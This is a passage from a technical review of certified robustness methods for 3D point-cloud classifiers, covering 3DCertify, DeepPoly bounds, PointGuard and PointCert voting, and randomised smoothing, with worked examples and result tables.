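Because the error term contains (θ − t)², halving the range cuts the distance between the lines to about a quarter. The verifier can therefore divide the range into small pieces, draw a new tangent for each piece and certify the pieces separately. If every piece passes, the network is robust over the whole range. Singh, Gehr and colleagues had already used this technique in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019) to prove that rotations of an image do not change its label.

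Most of the rotation experiments with 3DCertify use 2-degree pieces. For the point (1, 1, 1) and the piece from −1 to 1 degree, θ² is at most 0.0003, and the two lines are only 0.00015 apart. The gap for the full range of ±90 degrees is about 24,000 times as large.

The toy lamp from the definitions shows how this can change the verdict. A tilt of θ lowers the lamp's top to 0.9 cos θ, and the label changes when the top falls to 0.5, at about 56.3 degrees. The tangent at θ = 0 is a horizontal line at 0.9, and for tilts of up to θ₀ the error is at worst −0.45 θ₀². The lower line therefore stays above 0.5 for θ₀ below √(0.4/0.45) = 0.943 radians, or 54.0 degrees. Without splitting, the verifier gives no verdict for a range of ±55 degrees, although the network is robust there. With pieces of 2 degrees, it can certify ±56 degrees, because the lower line in the outermost piece never drops below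 0.503.

The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of axes. A range of ±60 degrees around one axis needs 60 pieces. With three axes, a range of ±5 degrees needs 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 pieces, and ±60 degrees would need 216,000. Lorenz and colleagues took about a minute to certify one piece for a cloud of 64 points, so certifying all 216,000 would take about five months per object.

### Carrying the bounds through the network

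For the second stage, 3DCertify uses an existing verifier, usually DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues had built for image networks. DeepPoly stores two numbers for each value in the network, a minimum and a maximum, as well as a lower and an upper bound that are linear in earlier values. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) notes that DeepPoly handles weighted sums exactly. A ReLU unit falls into one of these cases, where l and u are the lowest and highest possible input v:

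- If l is at least 0, the output equals v.
- If u is at most 0, the output is 0.
- If l is negative and u positive, the output is at most u(v − l)/(u − l), the straight line from 0 at v = l to u at v = u. The lower bound is either 0 or v, whichever encloses the smaller area.

Only the last case loses precision. DeepPoly could keep both lower bounds, but the number of constraints might then explode in later layers.

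To find the largest or smallest possible value of a unit, DeepPoly replaces each earlier value by its linear bound, then does the same with the values in that bound, until only the inputs remain. This is back-substitution. A small network that Singh and colleagues use as an example shows the benefit. It has two inputs a and b, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLU units,

p = max(0, a + b) and q = max(0, a − b).

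The true maximum of p + q is 2. Plain intervals only limit the sum to 4, because each unit can reach 2. DeepPoly uses the bounds p ≤ ½(a + b) + 1 and q ≤ ½(a − b) + 1. Adding them cancels b and gives p + q ≤ a + 2, which is at most 3.

The same cancellation helps in the final check. In the example, another ReLU unit, r, contributes to both class scores, which are p + q + r + 1 and r. DeepPoly bounds the first score between 1 and 5.5 and the second between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, so they do not establish which class wins. Subtracting the second score from the first before computing bounds removes r and leaves p + q + 1, which is at least 1, so the first class always wins.

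3DCertify continues back-substitution past the point coordinates to the rotation angle, so its linear bounds reflect that all points turn by the same angle. Suppose a unit adds the first two coordinates of the point (1, 1, 1) as it rotates around the third axis by an angle θ of up to 1 degree in either direction. The true sum is 2 cos θ, which lies between 1.9997 and 2. Separate intervals for the two coordinates would allow any sum between 1.965 and 2.035, because they lose the dependence on a shared angle. The coordinates' tangents at θ = 0 are 1 − θ and 1 + θ, so θ cancels in their sum, and the linear bounds match the true range to four decimal places.

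Back-substitution is also the slowest part of DeepPoly, according to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*. Even so, *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) still lists DeepPoly among the most widely used verifiers of its kind. Singh and colleagues designed it to remain sound despite rounding errors in computer arithmetic, which two earlier verifiers did not account for.

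### The maximum over all the points

PointNet's pooling layer is much harder to bound than a ReLU unit. Each of its 1,024 maxima is taken over the entire cloud, whereas a maximum in an image network usually covers a handful of values. Lorenz and colleagues measured the gap between DeepPoly's upper and lower bounds after each layer and found that it widened sharply after pooling.

DeepPoly's lower bound for a maximum is the input with the highest guaranteed minimum. This is sound because the maximum is never below any of its inputs. For the upper bound, DeepPoly generally uses a constant, the highest value that any input can reach. A constant doesn't depend on the inputs, so back-substitution stops there, before reaching the angle.

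Take y = max(x₁, x₂), with x₁ between −1 and 0.25 and x₂ between 0 and 1. DeepPoly's bounds are

x₂ ≤ y ≤ 1.

If x₂ is 0, y cannot exceed 0.25, yet the upper bound is still 1.

3DCertify first checks whether one input always exceeds the others, in which case the maximum is simply that input. Here it has to consider both possibilities, one region where x₁ is the larger and one where x₂ is. It computes the convex hull of the two regions, the smallest shape without dents that contains both. The hull has two sloping upper faces:

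y ≤ 0.2 + 0.2 x₁ + x₂ and y ≤ 0.25 + 0.75 x₂.

DeepPoly accepts only one upper bound for each value, so 3DCertify compares the highest values that the two can reach. These are 1.25 and 1, and it keeps the second bound. The result is

x₂ ≤ y ≤ 0.25 + 0.75 x₂.

The bound can be checked without the hull. If x₁ is the larger, y is at most 0.25, and the bound is always at least 0.25. If x₂ is the larger, the bound exceeds x₂ by 0.25 · (1 − x₂), which is never negative. The highest possible value of y is still 1, but the bound now falls as x₂ falls, so back-substitution can continue to the angle.

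The time needed to compute a hull grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so computing a single hull for a whole cloud is impractical. 3DCertify splits the inputs into small groups, bounds the maximum of each group, and repeats this on the results. Groups of eight reduce 1,024 values to 128, then 16, then 2, then 1. One large hull would in theory be more precise, but in a test on clouds of 64 points, groups of 4, 8 and 12 all certified 93.5 percent of objects. The time per cloud rose from 56 to 119 seconds as the groups grew from 4 to 12, and larger groups took more than three hours.

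A hull turned out not to be necessary. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for the upper bound, which they use in a verifier named MaxLin. Let xᵢ be the input with the highest possible value uᵢ, let lᵢ be its lowest possible value, and let uⱼ be the highest value that any other input can reach. Unless xᵢ always wins,

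y ≤ uⱼ + (xᵢ − lᵢ) · (uᵢ − uⱼ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ).

The right-hand side is always at least uⱼ, which covers the cases where another input is the largest, and at least xᵢ, which covers the rest. For the two-input example, the bound is 0.25 + 0.75 x₂, the same as the hull. It handles any number of inputs at once, so the inputs don't need to be grouped.

### How many objects 3DCertify certified

Lorenz and colleagues tested 100 random objects from ModelNet40, mostly as clouds of 64 points, and trained a separate PointNet for each cloud size. They calculated their percentages only over the objects that the network classified correctly, so the percentages are higher than certified accuracy as defined earlier. The rotation results are consistent with 92 such objects, in which case 95.7 percent would be 88 objects.

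The table gives the percentage certified when the rotation range is split into 2-degree pieces. The refined intervals come from a method for images that subdivides the parameter range 15,625 times.

| Axes | Range | Plain intervals | Refined intervals | 3DCertify, Taylor bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | ±20 degrees | 70.7 | 84.8 | 96.7 |
| One | ±60 degrees | 54.3 | 80.4 | 95.7 |
| Two | ±5 degrees | 6.5 | 10.9 | 89.1 |
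| Two | ±10 degrees | 3.3 | 4.3 | 73.9 |
| Three | ±2 degrees | 1.1 | 1.1 | 69.6 |
| Three | ±5 degrees | 0.0 | 1.1 | 58.7 |

The single-axis rotations are about the vertical axis, and the data preparation rotated every shape by a random angle about that same axis. The network had therefore learned to ignore such rotations, which probably explains much of the 95.7 percent. Its training did not include tilted shapes.

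With three axes, 3DCertify's success comes mostly from splitting. Without splitting, it certified 73.9 percent of objects for ±1 degree but only 8.7 percent for ±1.5 degrees. With 125 pieces, it certified 58.7 percent for ±5 degrees.

Lorenz and colleagues defend the small three-axis range by citing an attack by Zhao and colleagues that they say fooled PointNet 95 percent of the time with rotations of at most 2.81 degrees. They conclude that certificates for that network could not go much further. But the attack also distorted the shape. Rotation alone succeeded on only 18.0 percent of shapes at 5.63 degrees, so a better verifier might certify considerably more than 58.7 percent at ±5 degrees. The comparison is rough because Zhao and colleagues attacked a different PointNet.

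The guarantee covers rotations of a fixed set of points. When a scanner records a car from a new angle, it captures different points and misses different parts of the bodywork, so no rotation of the old point cloud reproduces the new scan.

3DCertify also works for part segmentation, in which a network labels each point with the part it belongs to, such as a wing or a chair leg. The segmentation version of PointNet attaches the global feature to the features of each point, which DeepPoly could not handle, so Lorenz and colleagues added bounds for the extra layers. On ShapeNet-Part, a dataset of shapes with labelled parts, they certified 95.6 percent of the correctly labelled points for rotations of ±10 degrees about the vertical axis, compared with 32.2 percent using plain intervals. For clouds of 1,024 points and rotations of ±5 degrees, they certified 95.5 percent. Each certificate applies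 to one point, so a cloud of 64 points with this success rate would still have two or three unproved labels on average.

### Shearing, tapering and twisting

The other distortions have one or two parameters, and Lorenz and colleagues certified them without splitting.

| Distortion of a 64-point cloud | Smaller range | Certified | Larger range | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shearing | ±0.02 | 93.5% | ±0.03 | 70.7% |
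| Tapering | ±0.1 | 81.5% | ±0.2 | 28.3% |
| Twisting | ±10 | 76.1% | ±20 | 23.9% |

The twist values are presumably degrees per unit of height, although the paper gives no unit.

Shearing moves a point to (x + θ₁z, y + θ₂z, z). This is linear in θ₁ and θ₂, so the Taylor bounds are exact, and a tighter enclosure of the input could not reduce the drop from 93.5 to 70.7 percent. The drop must come either from imprecise bounds inside the network or from objects that the network misclassifies after some shear.

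For comparison, Lorenz and colleagues also adapted DeepG, a method for images from *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunovic, Baader and colleagues, 2019). DeepG finds its lines by sampling and optimisation, and they approach the best possible lines as the effort increases. The adapted version, DeepG3D, certified the same share of objects as the Taylor bounds on most distortions, and Lorenz and colleagues describe it as slightly more precise in some cases. But for the wider twist combined with a rotation of ±1 degree, DeepG3D certified 16.3 percent of objects and the Taylor bounds 7.6 percent.

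The Taylor bounds are much faster to compute than DeepG3D's, taking 65 milliseconds instead of 65 seconds for a combined twist, taper and rotation. For a single rotation of a cloud with 300,000 points, about the size of a real laser scan, they took a tenth of a second, while DeepG3D took 25 minutes. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that this speed would suit real-time uses. However, these times exclude carrying the bounds through the network, which took about a minute for 64 points. The paper reports certificates for clouds of up to 2,048 points.

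### Larger clouds and inputs without a proof

To test the new bound for the maximum, Lorenz and colleagues certified rotations of ±3 degrees about the vertical axis without splitting:

| Points | DeepPoly's constant bound | 3DCertify's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95.1% | 97.5% |
| 32 | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| 64 | 91.3% | 93.5% |
| 128 | 72.2% | 81.1% |
| 256 | 51.1% | 66.7% |
| 512 | 39.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,024 | 28.1% | 37.1% |

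The new bound helps most for clouds of 256 points, where it raises the share of certified objects by 15.6 percentage points. At 1,024 points, the usual size in attack studies, nearly two thirds of the objects still have no certificate.

The last row probably reflects a loss of precision at the maximum that grows with the number of points, rather than greater fragility in larger clouds. Each size has its own network, so robustness could differ, but all these networks were trained with random rotations about the same axis, and a turn of 3 degrees seems unlikely to change the label of most 1,024-point objects. Splitting the range or running an attack restricted to the same rotations would help settle the question.

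A later comparison showed that 3DCertify had failed to certify some robust inputs. Xiao and colleagues ran several verifiers on the same normally trained PointNets and the same 100 objects, allowing each coordinate to move by up to 0.005. With 64 points per object, DeepPoly certified 32.6 percent of the correctly classified objects, 3DCertify 40.7 percent and MaxLin 47.7 percent. The last two figures correspond to 35 and 41 of 86 objects, so at least six objects that 3DCertify left undecided were robust. MaxLin was also faster, taking 37 seconds per object while 3DCertify took 96. With 256 points, both certified only 4.5 percent.

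### Training a network so that proofs succeed

Changing the network can also yield more certificates. Lorenz and colleagues compared three ways of training PointNet, using an l∞ distance of 0.01, roughly one percent of the object's size. Each point may move independently, so an adversary can change 192 coordinates in a cloud of 64 points, and splitting is no longer practical.

For adversarial training, they used a fast attack that takes a single gradient step. Provable training instead uses a verifier, which passes an interval around every coordinate of each training shape through the network. Training penalises the network for the worst scores that the resulting intervals allow, so it learns weights that classify shapes correctly and keep the intervals narrow.

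| Training | Accuracy, 64 points | Certified, 64 points | Accuracy, 256 points | Certified, 256 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 85.7% | 0.0% | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 22.2% | 85.6% | 3.2% |
| Provable | 77.6% | 91.4% | 79.1% | 84.7% |

The zero for normal training is probably close to the true value, since the attack by Sun and colleagues succeeded on about 92 percent of shapes at the same distance. The figures for adversarial training are harder to interpret, because the networks trained this way may well withstand many more changes than 3DCertify can prove they do.

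For clouds of 64 points, provable training lowers accuracy by 8.1 percentage points. The 91.4 percent is a share of correctly classified objects only, so about 71 percent of all objects are certified. That is still a large gain over a more accurate network with no certificates. Provable training also removes much of the difficulty with large clouds. A provably trained network for 2,048 points reached 77.4 percent accuracy, and 3DCertify certified 94.9 percent of its correct classifications.

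Replacing the maximum with an average removes the need to bound a maximum, since an average is a weighted sum, which DeepPoly handles exactly. With adversarial training, this raised the certified share from 22.2 to 47.7 percent at 64 points and from 3.2 to 43.7 percent at 256, but accuracy fell by 4 to 5 percentage points. With provable training, the average gave 72.7 percent accuracy and a certified share of 85.3 percent at 64 points, both lower than with the maximum. Lorenz and colleagues attribute these lower results to the intervals used in provable training, which are less precise for an average than for a maximum.

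## 2021 to 2023: guarantees by voting over parts of the point cloud

3DCertify needs the network's weights and does not cover added, deleted or replaced points. Querying the network on every possible cloud does not require the weights, but it is practical only up to about three deletions and infeasible for added points because they can go anywhere.

PointGuard (Liu et al., 2021) and PointCert (Zhang et al., 2023) avoid the problem by changing the classifier. They take small parts of the cloud, have an existing network label each part, and return the most common label. A few changed points affect only some of the parts. In the worst case, the network switches all of the affected parts to the same wrong label, so the proof checks whether the original label would still win. This check uses only the labels that the network gave to parts of the original cloud, so black-box access is enough.

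Both papers report a certified perturbation size for each cloud, the largest number of changed points for which this proof succeeds.

### Random subsets

PointGuard draws random subsets of k points from a cloud of n points. Let y be the label that the base classifier gives most often, and let p_y be its share among all possible subsets. The runner-up is e, with share p_e. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of n points, so the share of subsets that contain none of r particular points is

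q = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k).

Now let an adversary modify r points. Subsets without any of them are unchanged and keep their labels. The other subsets, a share of 1 − q, may get any label. In the worst case all of them used to vote for y and now vote for e, which lowers y's share by 1 − q and raises e's by the same amount. PointGuard's label therefore cannot change if

p_y − p_e > 2(1 − q).

Deletion is easier to withstand because removing a point only removes the subsets that contain it. This means y can lose votes but e cannot gain any, so the lead only has to exceed 1 − q. Adding points keeps all the old subsets and creates new ones, which might all vote for e, so the lead has to exceed C(n + r, k)/C(n, k) − 1.

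If an adversary mixes the three operations, the proof must cover every size the altered cloud could have. The worst case is when the size stays at n, at least whenever modifications can be certified at all, so a certificate for r modifications also covers any mixture with d ≤ r. Liu and colleagues derive these conditions from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a statistical result about telling two probability distributions apart, but counting subsets leads to the same formulas.

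Take a cloud of 1,024 points, subsets of 16 and 30 modified points. A random subset misses all 30 with probability

q = (994/1024) · (993/1023) · … · (979/1009) ≈ 0.62,

so the required lead is 2 × 0.38, or about 0.76. A vote of 90 percent for "chair" and 5 percent for "stool" is enough, while 80 and 10 percent is not.

The subsets have to be this small because larger ones are more likely to contain a modified point. With k = 64, the required lead would be 1.72, which is impossible because two shares can differ by at most 1. But a smaller k also lowers accuracy on unaltered clouds, because the base classifier has to recognise a shape from only k points.

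### Estimating the vote

A cloud of 1,024 points has about 6 × 10³⁴ subsets of 16, too many to count every vote. PointGuard samples 10,000 subsets and computes a lower bound on p_y and an upper bound on p_e using the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to bound a proportion from a sample. The proof uses these bounds in place of the true shares. The default error probability is α = 0.0001.

Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 subsets vote for "chair" and 500 for "stool", with 40 classes in total. The method divides α among the classes, which gives a lower bound of roughly 0.886 for "chair" and an upper bound of roughly 0.061 for "stool". The proven lead is then 0.825, compared with 0.85 in the sample. In a cloud of 1,024 points, this smaller lead reduces the certified perturbation size only from 34 to 33. Liu and colleagues also found that certified accuracy hardly depends on α or the number of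 samples once both are large enough.

If the two bounds overlap, PointGuard abstains and returns no label. This can also happen on an attacked cloud. The theorem concerns the true majority over all subsets, and an attack just within the certified size may leave y with a tiny lead. PointGuard draws a new sample of subsets for that cloud, and if the sample is too small to confirm the lead, the attack prevents an answer but does not cause a wrong one.

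### What PointGuard certified

An ordinary PointNet has trouble classifying objects from 16 points, so Liu and colleagues trained the base classifier on random subsets of points, which substantially raised certified accuracy. They tested the method with PointNet on ModelNet40 and with DGCNN on objects from ScanNet, a collection of scanned indoor scenes.

On ModelNet40, PointGuard reached a certified accuracy of 69.7 percent for 30 modified points. An attack with the same number of modifications reduced an ordinary PointNet's accuracy to zero, and voting over copies of the cloud with random noise added to every point certified nothing. The clouds in this test had 2,048 points, so any given point was half as likely to be picked as in the example above, and the required lead fell from 0.76 to about 0.42.

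The formulas can be set beside the paper's results for deletion:

| Change to a cloud of 2,048 points | Required lead, k = 16 | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points deleted | 0.33 | 73.4% |
| 30 points modified | 0.42 | 69.7% |
| 100 points deleted | 0.55 | 64.3% |
| 150 points deleted | 0.71 | 53.5% |

So for more than half of the test shapes, the correct label led the runner-up by over 70 percentage points when the network received only 16 random points. ModelNet40's categories are evidently easy to tell apart from very little data, and scanned objects with missing parts may well be harder.

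Liu and colleagues compare the deletion results with those of DUP-Net, the defence that removes stray points and refills the cloud. DUP-Net's published accuracy under one deletion attack was 76.1, 67.7 and 57.7 percent for the same three numbers of deleted points. PointGuard's figures are only 3 to 4 percentage points lower, and they hold for every possible deletion of that many points, whereas a stronger attack could lower DUP-Net's.

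In a second comparison, the PointGuard paper used ISO, Wicker and Kwiatkowska's search, to delete points. The undefended PointNet's accuracy under these attacks was sometimes higher than PointGuard's certified accuracy. The paper concluded that existing deletion attacks are too weak, and Zhang and colleagues later said the same of their own tests with ISO. PointNet may also withstand many of these deletions, and the experiments cannot distinguish the two explanations.

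### Disjoint parts

PointCert replaces the random subsets with a fixed division of the cloud into m non-overlapping parts. It writes each point's coordinates and any colour values as a string of digits, which a hash function turns into a large number. The remainder after dividing this number by m determines the point's part. The base classifier labels each non-empty part, and the most common label wins. PointCert breaks ties by choosing the label that comes first in the list of classes.

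PointCert assigns points to parts by hashing their coordinates because a point cloud has no order. If it numbered the points and assigned them by number, deleting the first point could shift all the others into different parts. With the hash, each point's part depends only on its own coordinates.

An added or deleted point therefore affects one part. A modified point can affect two, the part it leaves and the part it joins. In the worst case, each affected part switches from y to e, which reduces y's lead by two votes. Let M be the number of votes by which y leads, minus one if the strongest rival would win a tie. The certified perturbation size is

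- M/2, rounded down, for additions or for deletions
- M/4, rounded down, for modifications or any mixture.

Suppose m = 400, with 300 parts voting for "chair", 80 for "stool" and 20 for other classes, and "chair" comes before "stool" in the list of classes. The lead is 220 votes, so the certificate covers 110 additions, 110 deletions or 55 modifications. After 110 additions that each turn a "chair" vote into a "stool" vote, both labels have 190 votes, and "chair" wins the tie because it is listed first. If "stool" came first, M would be 219, and the certificate would cover 109 additions or deletions, or 54 modifications. Even with a unanimous vote, the certificate covers at most 200 additions or 100 modifications.

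This guarantee is deterministic because PointCert queries the base classifier once for each part and counts all the votes, without estimating anything. Repeating the calculation on the same cloud gives the same parts, labels and certified size, provided that the base classifier always gives the same output for the same input. The vote is also exact on an attacked cloud within the certified size, so PointCert returns y and never abstains.

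The proof does not require the hash function to be secure. An adversary who knows the function can vary the last decimal of an added point until it is assigned to any part they choose, but the worst case already allows for this. Zhang and colleagues used MD5, a cryptographic hash, because it spreads the points evenly across the parts. With 10,000 points and 400 parts, a part has 25 points on average and usually between 15 and 35. A simpler rule, based on the first four digits of the average coordinate, produced parts of less equal size and lower certified accuracy, because the base classifier is more likely to mislabel the smallest parts.

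Fixing the seed of PointGuard's random number generator would also make PointGuard deterministic. Zhang and colleagues tried this and obtained low certified accuracy. Once the draws are fixed, the proof can no longer assume that an added point is unlikely to appear in many subsets, and in the worst case a single added point influences all of them.

### What the black box has to be good at

The proof works for any base classifier, but a poor one wins few votes. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare three situations in which a company trains a network and a customer uses it:

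- The company trains the network in the usual way, on whole clouds, and the customer applies PointCert to it directly.
- The company trains the network on the small parts that PointCert will show it.
- The company trains on whole clouds, and the customer puts a second network in front that completes each part into a full shape before classification.

Training on parts gave the highest certified accuracy, followed by completion and then direct use. In an illustration of completion, the second network reconstructs recognisable shapes from at most 32 points each.

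An ordinary completion network is trained without feedback from the classifier. The customer therefore trains it to minimize both the distance between the completed shape and the real one and the classifier's error on the completed shape. Too much weight on the second term distorts the completed shapes and lowers certified accuracy again.

Minimising the classifier's error by gradient descent requires its weights. A customer without the weights can query the classifier, train a substitute to imitate its outputs, and use the substitute to train the completion network. This gave about the same certified accuracy as using the weights. Training this way requires the classifier's class scores, whereas the vote and the certificate need only its labels.

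The best results therefore depend on the company's cooperation. A customer who can query the network but not retrain it can still obtain valid certificates, but they cover fewer or smaller changes than in the main experiments.

### The comparison at 50 points

PointCert's main result is a certified accuracy of 79 percent on ModelNet40 when an adversary may add, delete or modify any 50 points, in any combination. Each cloud had 10,000 points, divided into 400 parts, and the base classifier was a PointNet trained on such parts. Labelling a cloud took less than 0.51 seconds. Because one modification counts as much as two additions or two deletions, the same 79 percent also holds for 100 additions or 100 deletions. An ordinary network's accuracy dropped substantially after an attack added or modified a single point out of 10,000.

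Zhang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of zero for PointGuard in the same test. They used subsets of k = 256 points so that both methods would have similar accuracy on unaltered clouds. PointGuard's formula rules out any certificate for 50 modified points with subsets of this size. A subset avoids all 50 with probability 0.27, so the required lead is twice the probability of including at least one, or about 1.45, but a lead cannot exceed 1. Even if every subset voted for the correct label, PointGuard could certify no more than 26 modified points.

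With k = 16, the setting in the original paper, the required lead would be only 0.15. The formulas give these leads for 50 changed points in a cloud of 10,000, as a share of all votes:

| Method | Points per vote | 50 modified | 50 added | 50 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGuard, k = 256 | 256 | 1.45 (impossible) | 2.64 (impossible) | 0.73 |
| PointGuard, k = 25 | 25 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
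| PointGuard, k = 16 | 16 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| PointCert, m = 400 | about 25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When each vote is based on 25 points, PointGuard needs only about half the lead in votes that PointCert needs. Modifying a point affects two of PointCert's parts, but in PointGuard the new point replaces the old one in the same subsets. Deleting a point removes some of PointGuard's votes, whereas a PointCert part that loses a point still votes, possibly for a different label.

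Liu and colleagues' results suggest what PointGuard could have achieved. At 50 deletions, the correct label led by more than 0.33 for 73.4 percent of their test shapes. If 16 points drawn from 10,000 are about as informative as 16 drawn from 2,048, the lead would exceed the 0.15 needed here for at least that share of shapes. PointGuard would then certify about 73 percent or more, close to PointCert's 79 percent. This estimate is rough, partly because Zhang and colleagues trained the base classifiers on only half of the ModelNet40 training shapes and kept the other half for the customer's completion network.

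The PointCert paper tests PointGuard with other values of k in an appendix. With a very small k, PointGuard tolerated more changed points, but its accuracy without any attack was much lower than PointCert's. The paper attributes the drop to PointGuard's use of estimated vote shares. However, with 10,000 samples and the original error probability, sampling should reduce PointGuard's accuracy only on clouds where the vote shares of the top two labels are within about 5 percentage points of each other. A very small k also gives the base classifier fewer points than one of PointCert's parts does, which may explain more of the difference.

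The reported gap of 79 percentage points comes mostly from the rule of matching accuracy on unaltered clouds, which is reasonable for a user who will not accept lower accuracy. The gap does not show that random subsets cannot certify 50 modified points. PointCert's clearer advantages are that its certificates cannot be false by chance and that it needs only 400 queries per cloud, while PointGuard makes 10,000 by default.

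### A certificate for a different classifier

PointNet's accuracy of zero under 30 modifications is compatible with PointGuard's 69.7 percent because they are different classifiers. PointNet labels the whole cloud at once, so one set of well-placed points can dominate its maxima. PointGuard votes over small subsets of the cloud, most of which contain none of those points.

The certificate therefore does not measure how robust the base classifier is. Finding out whether a network already in use can be made to misclassify a shape requires analysing that network, for instance with 3DCertify or an exhaustive search. If the network can be replaced, the voting classifier is an alternative, but it needs many more queries and is slightly less accurate on unaltered shapes.

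Voting can make a classifier less robust. The toy lamp has two high points, A and B. In the majority classifier described earlier, the toy network labels all six pairs of points, and "lamp" leads by 5/6 − 1/6 = 2/3. PointGuard's formula requires a lead of more than 1/2 for one deletion and more than 1 for one modification, so the majority classifier has a certificate for one deletion but not for one modification.

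The missing certificate is no fault of the proof. If an adversary moves A to the floor, only the three pairs that contain B still vote "lamp", and the vote is tied. The toy network on its own would have seen B and returned "lamp" without difficulty. The effect is larger for additions:

| Change | Smallest change that fools the toy network | Smallest change that fools the majority of pairs |
|---|---|---|
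| Deleting points | 2 | 2 |
| Modifying points | 2 | 1 (a tie) |
| Adding points | none exists | 4 |

Adding four points near the floor brings the number of low points to six. These six points form 15 pairs that vote "table", while 13 other pairs vote "lamp".

A PointNet has the opposite weakness, since a few added points can raise its maxima and change the label. Splitting the cloud limits the influence of those points. Whether voting helps depends on the base classifier, and measurements on ModelNet40 indicate that it helps PointNet a great deal.

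### What "tight" means

PointGuard and PointCert both prove that their bounds are tight, but this does not mean that an adversary can always succeed against a given classifier just beyond the certified size. PointGuard proves that, for any number of changed points above the certified size, there is some base classifier with vote shares consistent with the measured bounds, and some altered cloud, for which the majority label changes or ties. PointCert proves that changing one more point than the certified size defeats some base classifier with the same vote counts.

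The proofs construct such a classifier. It gives each original part its observed label and every part the adversary has changed the runner-up label. PointCert's proof, for example, adds one point to each of the required number of parts and defines the classifier so that all of those parts switch to the runner-up label.

A real network rarely behaves like this worst case. In a cloud of 2,048 points with 30 modified, about a fifth of PointGuard's subsets of 16 contain a modified point, and most of those contain exactly one. In the worst case, the modified points change the label of every one of these subsets from the correct one to the same wrong one. An adversary would probably need to modify more points to change the vote, so r* for the voting classifier may be well above the certified size.

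Because the guarantee is tight, no better one can be proved from the vote counts alone. Any improvement has to use information about the base classifier, which Liu and colleagues suggest for future work. For a PointNet, a verifier could in principle check whether the vote of an affected subset can change at all, but it would need the weights, so the method would no longer work with only black-box access.

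### Small movements of many points

Both methods count a point as modified even if it moves only slightly. If a scanner's error shifts every point by a millimetre, every point counts as modified. PointCert's hash then assigns nearly every point to a different part, and the certificate no longer applies, although the base classifier would probably assign the same label. The same happens when the whole object rotates by a degree.

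Voting over parts is suited to defending against an adversary who can change a few points drastically, for example by placing small objects near a car or hiding a small part of its surface. Fifty points are 0.5 percent of PointCert's clouds, and 30 are 1.5 percent of PointGuard's, so a large obstruction easily exceeds the limit of either certificate. To defend against slight shifts of all the points, *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) keeps the majority vote but divides the cloud into frequency bands.

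### Successors

PointCert still seems to be the most recent general scheme for added, deleted and modified points. *CAP* (2023) also includes an algorithm for certifying a point cloud classifier, but the algorithm is for the paper's own framework, which changes how the network pools its features and how it is trained. Recent work on 3D robustness has often aimed at ordinary corruption without proofs. *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* (Li, Ma and Yin, 2026) reviews earlier approaches and names only one certified defence for 3D classification, PointGuard, from 2021.

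The idea spread further outside 3D. Zhang and colleagues had suggested extending PointCert to graphs, and *AGNNCert* (2025) describes a similar method for graphs, GNNCert. It hashes a graph's edges or nodes into subgraphs, has a network label each subgraph and derives a deterministic guarantee from the vote. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) divides the features of fixed-size inputs into disjoint sets and trains a separate model on each set, whereas PointCert uses one network for all its parts.

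Later methods also use random subsets. *MMCert* (2024) samples from each input of a model that combines several kinds of data. *AdaptDel* (2025) randomly deletes elements from sequences and adjusts the deletion rate to the input's length, which raised certified accuracy most for long sequences. Point clouds also vary in size, and PointGuard's results at k = 16 and k = 256 show how much can depend on a single fixed setting.

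## 2021 to 2025: guarantees by random noise and by frequency bands

Randomised smoothing can certify robustness to small movements of all the points, which voting over parts cannot. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, has the base network label them, and returns the most common label. A small movement of the input hardly changes which noisy copies are likely, so it cannot change the vote by much, however the base network behaves. The method needs only the network's labels.

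### Noise on every coordinate

The basic version adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to all 3n coordinates. Let p_y be the probability of the most common label y over the noise, and p_e that of the runner-up. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021), in *DeformRS*, state the guarantee in this form: the label stays the same for every movement with an l2 distance of at most

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_y) − Φ⁻¹(p_e)).

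Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326. If σ is 0.05, p_y is 0.99 and the other labels have a combined probability of at most 0.01, then R = 0.05 · 2.326 = 0.116. One point may move by 0.116 while the rest stay in place, or all 1,024 points may move by about 0.0036 each.

The formula comes from a worst case. Moving the cloud by a distance d moves the centre of the noise by d. Among all base classifiers that return y for 99 percent of the noisy copies, the probability of y falls most for one with a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the movement. This boundary lies 2.326 standard deviations from the original cloud, and the movement brings the cloud d/σ standard deviations closer to it. With σ = 0.05, y therefore has a probability of at least Φ(1.326) = 0.908 after a movement of 0.05, and no other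 label can exceed 0.092. At 0.116, both bounds reach one half.

The certifier estimates these probabilities from samples, using the same Clopper-Pearson bounds as PointGuard, so the number of samples limits the radius R. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all receive the label y, the lower bound on p_y at an error probability of 0.001 is only 0.993, and R cannot exceed about 2.46σ.

As with voting, the certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network. With σ = 0.2, about 99.9 percent of the toy lamp's noisy copies have a point above 0.5, which gives R = 0.60. The toy network itself returns "table" at a distance of 0.5, when A and B have both sunk to a height of 0.5. But 79 percent of the noisy copies of that shape still have a point above 0.5, so the smoothed classifier correctly keeps its certified label.

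Noise can also make a classifier fail. If a table consists of 1,024 points, all at height 0.1, noise with σ = 0.2 gives each point a 2.3 percent chance of rising above 0.5. Almost every noisy copy then has at least one such point, so the smoothed toy network classifies the table as a lamp. PointNet also relies on maxima, which stray points can raise, so training the base network on noisy shapes helps.

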